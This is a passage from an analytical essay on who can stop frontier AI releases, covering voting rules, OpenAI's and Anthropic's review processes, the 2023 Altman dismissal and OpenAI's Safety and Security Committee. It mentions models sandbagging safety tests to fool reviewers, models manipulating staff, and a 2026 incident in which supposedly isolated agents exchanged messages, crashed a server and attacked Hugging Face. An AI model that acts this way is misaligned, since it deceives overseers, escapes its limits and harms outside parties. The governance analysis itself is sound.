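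Sah and Stiglitz derived a general condition for when unanimity is the best rule. It uses the ratio of the expected harm from bad projects to the expected gain from good ones if the organisation accepted everything. Unanimity is best if this ratio is at least (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂) × (*p*₁/*p*₂)^(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of members, *p*₁ is the chance that a member approves a good project and *p*₂ is the chance that a member approves a bad one. For the three reviewers, this threshold is 0.125 × 4.5², or about 2.5. They also showed that the best number of required approvals rises as the projects get worse. An AI company whose models become more dangerous with each generation should therefore expect to need a stricter rule than the one it started with.

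For frontier models, the condition for unanimity is fairly easy to meet. If holding back a safe model costs $1 billion and one model in 100 is dangerous, unanimity is best when releasing a dangerous model would do more than about $250 billion of harm on average. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at roughly that scale. However, not every release of a dangerous model ends in disaster, so the average harm could be much lower than the worst case.

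### One report and one employer

The 0.8% figure holds only if the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same evidence. At OpenAI, staff compile the results of the automated tests into one Capabilities Report for the SAG. If a model deliberately underperforms in those tests (sandbagging), every member of the group sees the same reassuring scores.

Suppose that each reviewer still misses 20% of dangerous models, but half of these misses come from a misleading report that fools everyone. Requiring all three to approve then lets through 10.1% of dangerous models, 10% because of misleading reports and about 0.1% because of independent mistakes. That is more than twelve times as many as when all the mistakes were independent. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because a hundred people with the same misleading report would still approve that 10%.

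It would be better to give one reviewer different evidence. OpenAI allows the SAG to ask outside experts for an independent opinion on the evidence, but does not require it to. OpenAI also says that if a model can sandbag, the company will either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities. This approach is sensible if someone notices the sandbagging.

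Working for the same company makes the reviewers' errors even more alike. If they all own shares in it, the prospect of a profitable launch biases them all toward approval. A reviewer may also hesitate to be the only one who objects. Sharing the work may make each of them less careful, in which case each person's error rate rises as the company adds reviewers. Three approvals from one department may therefore provide little more protection than one.

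### The unilateralist's curse

Even a company that requires unanimity belongs to an industry that works like a polyarchy, because any one company can proceed without the others' agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but each estimates its value with some error. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is much too optimistic. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise even when nobody is selfish or generally biased towards acting.

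In their model, *V* is the true value of the step and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If the step is harmful, the chance that at least one of *N* members goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. Suppose publishing the weights of a certain kind of AI model would be harmful, with *V* one standard deviation of the errors below zero. A single developer would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. If five developers had such a model and judged independently, at least one would publish about 58% of the time.

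The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a step, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group blocks too many good proposals. This is an argument against giving every employee at an AI company a permanent veto, because among 1,000 employees somebody would almost always object. The more people who can stop a model, the weaker each person's power to stop it should be. A company could reasonably let thousands of employees impose a one-hour hold but give only a handful a veto.

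Bostrom and colleagues proposed that when any one of several people can act alone, each should be more reluctant to do so. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of an action's value, but when four people can each act, each should act only if their own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who alone wants to block a release should ask why nobody else does. This is good advice if the others have studied the evidence and feel free to object. If they haven't read the report, or fear for their jobs, their silence is very weak evidence about the AI model.

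Their principle also has critics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an online forum, points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support the principle. An employee who warns the public without permission also acts unilaterally, and the public may welcome the warning. For releases, the case for caution is stronger when the step is irreversible. A company can lift a mistaken hold after a week, losing only that week, but it cannot take back weights it published by mistake.

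### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's SAG cannot block a launch, so the chief executive is like the single reviewer in the example, but with advisers. Careful advice should reduce the 20% error rate, but advisers improve safety only if their objections carry more weight than their approval. Suppose a chief executive who is eager to launch accepts the SAG's approval without much further thought, and overrules its objections whenever he or she concludes that the model is safe. The launch then goes ahead if either of them approves. With the same error rates, 36% of dangerous models would get through, compared with 20% if the chief executive had decided alone.

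If Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) judged independently, requiring both to approve would let through 4% of dangerous models and block 19% of safe ones. Adding the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), as Anthropic must when its case rests largely on marginal risk, would let through about 0.2% of dangerous models and block 34% of safe ones. Here, too, the errors are probably far from independent, because all four receive the same report and the chief executive and the RSO may have nearly identical shareholdings. However, Anthropic is trying to have outside reviewers finish before the board and trustees begin, which would give both groups a second source of evidence.

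If OpenAI's directors reversed 80% of the chief executive's approvals of dangerous models, 4% of dangerous models would stay in use, the same share as under Anthropic's two-signature requirement. But the models the directors caught would have been in use until the directors acted.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) compares provisions for halting AI in laws and company policies. It lists no binding provision in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. For OpenAI, it lists the promise to halt development of Critical models, but that promise gives no engineer or adviser the power to enforce it.

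### Proposals for a stop inside the company

*Who Can Say No?* distinguishes technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. OpenAI's system for cutting off its research models within 35 seconds provides technical control, but it provides institutional control only if the people authorized to order a cutoff are free to do so.

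Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to have a supervisor with authority to stop. As a first step, each laboratory would publish who can stop a model and who answers for each decision to go ahead, which it could do alone and without slowing down. A contract would later give an outsider the authority to stop, and eventually a law would make the arrangement permanent. The researchers also ask for proof that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or a statement that neither has happened. This is a good test that takes little effort. A stop that nobody has tried might fail simply because the person on duty doesn't know whom to call.

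They warn against treating the number of stops as a score. A supervisor who wanted to look strict could raise it by stopping harmless projects, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a more detailed design for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run. One designated person would carry out the order and, while on duty, would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. If they could not resolve the concern, the board would decide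 whether to resume.

Going ahead would be much harder than stopping. Technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board at several checkpoints, including before training, before internal use and before the model received access to new systems, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. The design combines several kinds of stop power, since anyone can impose a short hold, which can then become a stop that only the board can lift.

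An AI company could easily copy the first part, but the second is harder because the proposal assumes a board of technical experts and a project without competition from other American companies. A part-time board at a company with commercial rivals would find four or five supermajority votes per model a heavy burden. It could reserve them for the steps that are hardest to undo, just as the proposal requires only simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions.

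The two companies also disagree about whether outsiders should be able to stop a deployment. Under OpenAI's 2026 proposal for regulating frontier AI, an outside evaluator could not block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Anthropic's own policy does not give anyone outside the company that much power.

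### What a wrong stop costs

Holding back a safe model deprives people of its benefits, and Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can also reduce a project's value because competitors act in the meantime. The length of the delay depends partly on how the company organises its reviews. In a hierarchy the reviewers work one after another, so three two-week reviews take six weeks. A committee whose members review the model at the same time takes two weeks. The committee uses more reviewer time, because in a hierarchy later reviewers never see the models that earlier ones reject, but that extra time is a small loss compared with a month's delay to a frontier model.

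A stop also does less harm if it is temporary. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo supporting mandatory government vetting, recommends that decisions to block or release a model be time-bound and reversible as far as possible. If the three reviewers who must all approve take a second look at every model they rejected, and their second judgments are independent of the first, the share of safe models still on hold falls from 27.1% to 7.3%, while the share of dangerous models released rises only from 0.8% to 1.6%. The company would need new evidence or new reviewers to make the second judgments independent. Asking the same tired people again on the same evening mostly tests how long they can resist pressure, as it did with Thiokol's engineers.

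Another objection is that a safety officer who could veto every launch might use that power to demand a bigger budget or a say in unrelated matters. OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" suggests that it had a similar worry. Short holds reduce the problem, because a one-day delay gives little leverage. The company can also require written safety reasons for every stop and let the board lift those that have none. Similar limits would deter a saboteur or a spy, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers a real risk of letting anyone halt training. Its milder alternative is to let staff request a pause that a compliance team must review quickly. This would reduce the risk of sabotage but make it slower to stop training in an emergency.

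A chief executive can also offer promotion or reappointment to an officer in return for letting a launch proceed. This is a reason to give the authority to stop a launch to someone whose pay and career do not depend on it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend.

A stop order can also fail to cover the dangerous activity. A veto over releases would not have affected the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that cannot sell a blocked model may use it more internally. A useful power to stop therefore has to specify which activities it covers, including training, internal use and the model's access to other systems. Stopping all of them at once would usually be excessive, and someone whose only option is to stop everything will hesitate to use it.

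The hardest cases are those in which stopping is dangerous. If hospitals were using a model to find and repair security flaws in their systems, halting it would leave them exposed. Halting a model that monitors other models would be similarly risky. In the reviewers' example, a dangerous release would ordinarily have to be 250 times as bad as an ordinary delay for unanimity to be the best rule. If holding back one of these protective tools did 20 times as much harm as holding back an ordinary model, that figure would rise to about 5,000.

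Companies can prepare for this by deciding what each system should fall back to. A company might keep the security model available to hospitals that already use it but take no new customers, and return the monitor to the last version that worked. The engineer on duty could then order the fallback without judging whether switching everything off would make matters worse.

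## The board's right to reverse, and OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI's board stop a model, but only by reversing the chief executive's decision after he has chosen to go ahead. In November 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within five days. That crisis tested the board's power to dismiss a chief executive, not its right to reverse his decisions, which OpenAI published on 18 December 2023, almost four weeks after his return. The power to dismiss still matters for reversals because it may be the board's only threat if the chief executive ignores one.

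### What a reversal right needs

Directors cannot reverse a launch they don't know about. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in 2026 that she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom updates by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, also a director when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released it without any communication with the directors. In OpenAI's defence, ChatGPT ran on a model closely related to ones customers could already use, and the company expected only modest interest. But it had a million users within five days, and by then a board that objected would have had to withdraw a very popular product.

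The company must also still be able to undo the decision. The best time to reverse a launch is after the decision but before the launch. A later reversal disrupts customers who have built on the model. Reversal comes too late once the company has published the weights, or once agents in training have attacked someone.

Even well-informed directors may not want to act, because a majority of them would have to overrule an executive who knows the model better than they do.

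Finally, the board needs a way to enforce its decision if management resists. A chief executive could stall, for example by insisting that a safe withdrawal would take a month. The directors could give orders to other staff, but their main sanction is a credible threat to dismiss the chief executive.

If each of these conditions held independently in four cases out of five, the board would reverse only about 41% of the decisions it should. The conditions are probably not independent, though, because directors who doubt that they could dismiss the chief executive have less reason to ask hard questions.

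### The vote to dismiss Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining members had not agreed on replacements. With only six members, four votes were enough to remove Altman, and the outsiders needed Sutskever's.

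Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He had also discussed the idea with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the board's request, he set out his evidence of Altman's dishonesty in a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI (2023) announced that Murati would become interim chief executive. According to Fortune (2023), the board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work.

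The charge was serious because the board's oversight depended on what management told it. But the announcement gave no examples, so employees and investors had to take the accusation on trust.

### What the directors said they had not been told

In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had more than once given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he had lied to other directors to try to remove her after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.

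The disputed safety approvals are the most directly relevant to go/no-go decisions. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that the outside directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

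According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal.

David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that its version of events was true. If it was, he is right, because the purpose of a safety review is to find out whether a model is safe, and a lucky result doesn't excuse skipping it.

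McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and resistance to oversight. She testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Toner said that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any one incident. This may help explain why they struggled to justify themselves. Each incident in a pattern usually has a plausible innocent explanation, and a board that publishes only one or two incidents looks petty.

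Some of the evidence was also second-hand. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had relied heavily on Murati for his document and had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. That was a reason to investigate further before the vote.

### From dismissal to settlement

Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion according to Fortune (2024), had almost no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got a clear explanation. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

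The board could not keep the support of even Murati, whom it had chosen to take over. She had helped Sutskever document Altman's behaviour, but she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Fortune (2026) reports that when Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

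On Sunday, 19 November, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. The remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, though Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because the employees could keep working together at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power.

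Many of them also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Nobody can tell how many signed for the money, out of loyalty to Altman or because the board had not explained itself. As a further reason, Toner said in her podcast interview that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him.

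Sutskever signed as well. He later called switching sides a "Hail Mary" and said he had feared for the company's survival. The three outside directors still held three of the four remaining votes. No shareholder could remove them and no court had ordered them to reconsider, so they were legally free to hold out. But they might have ended up governing a company with hardly any staff.

The two sides settled late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, both without board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a director. OpenAI announced that the new board would give Microsoft a non-voting observer and form an independent committee to oversee a review of the events. The old board had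 failed to remove Altman, but it had obtained an investigation, and he did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### What the WilmerHale review concluded

Altman says the board ambushed him. According to Quartz (2026), he testified in 2026 that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors gave little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming.

The review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, partly supports him. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

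This last phrase is weaker than a finding that the removal wasn't warranted, which is how Good Morning America reported it. A board may have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive whose conduct doesn't oblige it to. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024).

WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. Taylor repeated this in 2024 when Toner's podcast interview revived the dispute. The finding and her account of the safety approvals can both be true. The directors said that they could not rely on what Altman told them, some of which was about safety reviews. They did not claim that a particular model was dangerous. This distinction is not very reassuring for oversight, because a board with false information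 about a safety review cannot tell whether a model is dangerous.

9to5Mac (2024) pointed out that the summary doesn't give the reason for the loss of trust. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale believed the directors' examples. The committee behind the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. This is a good reason to want the full report, though it doesn't make the committee's conclusions wrong.

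### The trial and its outcome

The trial in *Musk v. Altman* could have settled some of this. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman. The testimony went well beyond WilmerHale's summary, because participants described particular incidents under oath and lawyers cross-examined several of them.

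On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, Fortune (2026) reported. No court has therefore decided whether Altman misled his directors. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

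Most of the witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Murati now runs a competing company, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Sutskever also has a competing company, but his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified. His testimony is somewhat more persuasive because he had a great deal to lose from damaging the reputation of OpenAI's chief executive. Murati, Toner and McCauley also described similar behaviour, but their accounts are not fully independent because they had discussed some of it with one another or with Sutskever in 2023.

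### How OpenAI wrote the right down

The first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI labelled a beta, let the board "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" where necessary. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) presented this as a further sign that OpenAI was strengthening its board after the crisis. Boards can normally overrule management anyway, so the provision created little new legal power. It was useful because directors who overruled management could cite a published procedure and would not seem to be staging another coup.

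Version 2, of April 2025, kept the sentence almost word for word. The provisions around it changed more.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or designee | "Default decision-maker" | Makes "all final decisions" |
| Review of decisions | Whole board | SSC |
| Power to reverse | Board | Board |
| Information for directors | Regular reports and documents, without asking | Visibility into processes; reports on demand |
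| Appointing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Outside checks on tests | Audits, which the board could request | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and it is available |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |

Most of these changes make the right harder to use. In 2023 a director could have objected that a model's risk score was "high" when the rules allowed only "medium". In 2025 a director has to argue that the chief executive has misjudged whether the safeguards are sufficient, and has no express right to request an audit that might settle the matter. The old scores also rested on judgment, and OpenAI gave a sound technical reason for no longer repeating the tests on a safeguarded model. But a director can more easily persuade colleagues to overrule management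 when it has visibly broken a rule.

The move to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have the opposite effect, since a small group with a defined task is more likely to read the reports closely.

No reversal under either version is publicly known. Directors may have agreed with every decision, persuaded management privately before a vote was necessary, or missed something. OpenAI has not promised to disclose a reversal, so outsiders could mistake a delay ordered by the board for management's own decision.

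### Could a better-prepared board have won?

One reading of the crisis is that employees and investors can defeat any board, whatever its legal powers. Toner and McCauley came close to this view in *The Economist* in May 2024, arguing from their experience at OpenAI that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. McCauley testified that she had believed OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. It did in a narrow sense, because Microsoft had no vote and could not remove a director. But no charter can stop employees from resigning, and Microsoft could still hire them.

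Alternatively, this board may have lost because it was badly prepared. It had no interim chief executive who supported the decision, no explanation ready for employees, and no plan for its largest investor. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the first weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plans. He acknowledged that the process had seemed rushed, and in his deposition he blamed the directors' inexperience.

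Toner has partly answered this by saying that the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had heard of it. A board that consults widely does give the chief executive time to organise, but this explains only why the directors were silent before the vote. Once Altman was out, the directors could have published a few documented incidents while protecting their sources, or at least told Murati and Nadella why they had acted.

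Poor preparation probably explains why the opposition was almost unanimous. An employee who knew nothing of the disputed safety approvals had little reason to side with the board, and even Murati, who knew a lot, wanted a better explanation. Pressure from staff and investors explains why the directors couldn't wait for tempers to cool. A better-prepared board might have kept the support of Murati, Sutskever and perhaps a third of the employees, which could have been enough to sustain the dismissal, though the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have favoured Altman. One failed dismissal can't show that every board would fail, but the pressure on OpenAI's directors would be greater today because its employees own much more valuable shares.

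People at OpenAI also disagreed about whether the company's collapse would count as a failure. The New York Times reported that when executives warned the directors that the company might collapse, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. This is logically correct for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Sutskever, for one, was not willing to let the company be destroyed.

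Reversing one release would provoke much less resistance than dismissing a popular founder. Few employees would resign over a month's delay to a model, and Microsoft would be unlikely to offer to hire the whole company. A board that would lose a fight like that of 2023 could therefore still reverse a release, as long as the chief executive obeyed. If the chief executive refused, the directors would have to fall back on dismissal, but they could tell staff that they had ordered the company not to launch a particular model and the chief executive had launched it anyway, which is a far better explanation than they had in 2023.

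## Board committees and trusts that can delay a release

A board that can only reverse launches has to learn of each one and then find a majority to undo it. If the company must satisfy a committee of directors before any launch, management has to go to the directors first. OpenAI has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its powers raise some doubt about whether Sam Altman still has final authority over releases, regardless of the wording of the Preparedness Framework.

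### Approval before a launch, or reversal after it

Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model on a Tuesday. On the Friday before, a committee of four directors asks how often the model's filters fail in languages other than English, and staff need eight days to find out. If the committee has an approval right, the launch is delayed until the answer arrives, and a two–two split then blocks it. If the committee has only a reversal right, the model has been on sale for four days when the answer arrives, and withdrawing it requires a majority, so a two–two split leaves it on sale.

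Whether a committee must approve a release or can only reverse it also affects how much management tells the directors. An executive who needs the committee's consent will want its members to have the test results early, since every unanswered question delays the release, while one who only has to avoid a reversal may do better if the directors ask nothing.

Requiring a committee's approval also has drawbacks. Busy directors can delay a launch just by being slow, and a committee that has approved a model shares responsibility for it. If the model then causes harm, the same directors may have to investigate a decision they helped make.

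### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

The SSC began as an advisory body that could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that its board had formed the committee, led by the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and with Altman as a member. The committee had 90 days to produce its first recommendations.

In September 2024, OpenAI's board gave its safety committee new authority in a written resolution, and Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its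 concerns.

At that point, the board could have taken the power back from the committee as easily as it had granted it. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made this harder. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Both attorneys general made the committee part of their terms for not objecting.

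### The agreements with California and Delaware

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) contains the most detailed version. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two.

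However, the rule excludes fewer arguments than it seems to. A director who cannot argue for a quick launch on the grounds that shareholders want the revenue could still argue, perhaps sincerely, that the mission needs the revenue, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

The committee can also require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. The committee can therefore stop a release without having to show that the chief executive misjudged the safeguards.

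California required a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the right covers every launch, Altman has lost the final authority that Appendix B of the framework gives him. OpenAI wrote Appendix B six months before the agreements, so the agreements are probably the better guide to who has the final say. But when OpenAI described its release process in November 2026, it still said only that the committee may oversee decisions.

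The wording of the approval right is also unclear. The right is to be "consistent with current practice", but OpenAI has not explained what that practice was. The committee may have to approve each model before launch, or it may only receive notice, with the launch going ahead unless it objects. In the second case, a failure to respond could count as consent. The contract should settle this, but OpenAI has not published it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution either. Without these documents, outsiders also can't tell which decisions count as safety and security decisions, or who decides that.

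These promises are still firmer than anything in the framework, because a court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the memorandum. But while the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, the memorandum doesn't expressly require his consent. The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group also depends on a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board can choose to give up.

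Experts disagreed about how much this would achieve. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

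### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter had a chance to answer Weissman within days. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the Associated Press asked him in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, and he declined to say because its proceedings were confidential.

He did answer on 12 May 2026, under oath, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had delayed a model by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He added that the company had not pushed back. Nobody has publicly disclosed which models were delayed, why, or for how long.

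The informal delays may be the more important part of this testimony. A question can delay a launch only if the launch has to wait for the answer, so OpenAI's managers apparently treat the committee's final review as a required step before launch, which makes it work like an approval right whatever the contract says.

The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. Altman and his colleagues may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for delays that matter little to OpenAI, such as three days for a minor model. A request to hold back a flagship model for two months while a rival launched its own would be a much better test, and there is no sign that the committee had made one by May.

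Kolter was not a neutral witness either, since he was describing his own committee at a trial where OpenAI benefited from showing that its non-profit still mattered. But he was under oath, and the committee's records could presumably have contradicted him. His testimony is some evidence that the committee has influence, but it doesn't show that the committee would prevail if management resisted. He also testified before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the committee's part in those decisions is unknown.

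### Who knew and who decided before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test for the committee because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for about two months. The table follows the account by Not For Private Gain, which draws on news coverage and OpenAI's reports.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|---|
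| From May | Supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages | Noticed, but did not understand the significance | Not known |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from a test of the models | Advised that stopping the test "was not required" | Not known |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired it and resumed testing | Not known |
| Mid-July | Nothing, for about a week, about their models' role in the attack | Learned of it only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Not known |
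| From 21 July | Their own models were responsible | Told the public and investigated | Oversees the investigation |

Nobody was proposing to release a model at any of these points, so a committee that approved only releases would have had nothing to decide. California's memorandum, however, covers "model development and deployment", so the committee could probably have stopped the tests if it had known about them. The unpublished contract might show whether anyone had to tell the committee.

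It is also unclear who, if anyone, in senior management knew. The staff who responded to the activity on 27 June advised against stopping the test, but the account does not identify who accepted their advice or who allowed testing to resume on 7 July.

The best time to seek outside consent was before testing resumed. Testing had already stopped, and a few more days' pause would have done little harm compared with an escape. Someone could have phoned Kolter between 4 and 7 July. A standing rule requiring a director's agreement to resume testing after an escape would have guaranteed that call. It might not have prevented the attack, because the staff believed they had fixed the problem, and a director who relied on their account could well have agreed. But explaining the crash to an outsider might have led somebody to ask what else the agents had been doing since May.

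An OpenAI employee said afterwards that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If the committee knew about them, it either judged them minor, which may have been reasonable at the time, or failed to act. If it didn't know, its access to information was inadequate. As chair, Kolter may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything further they get on AI safety and security. But this access helps little if management hasn't told the directors about an incident or doesn't know about it.

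OpenAI has said that the committee oversees its investigation of the incident. The critics consider this appropriate, and it is hard to think of a better body inside the company. But the investigation should establish whether the committee ought to have known earlier, and its members cannot judge that impartially. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his views.

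### Part-time directors on overlapping boards

Even a committee with strong powers needs independence and time. In early September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The other committee members therefore help run the business whose models they review. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together.

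Directors who sit on both OpenAI boards hear about a launch long before the committee has to decide on it, and on safety they must put the mission first in both roles. But a director who supported a growth plan at one meeting will find it awkward at the next to delay the model the plan depends on. OpenAI agreed to train these directors every year in their duties to each board, though OpenAI Group's own compliance chief provides the training with outside lawyers.

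Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The committee member among them is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. He voted to remove Altman in 2023, so a commercial tie doesn't prove that a director will be lenient. However, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by appointing directors without such ties.

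The committee's members work part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". Safety research probably belongs where the models are, but the committee's job is to check that research, which takes people who can read a long technical report and find what is missing.

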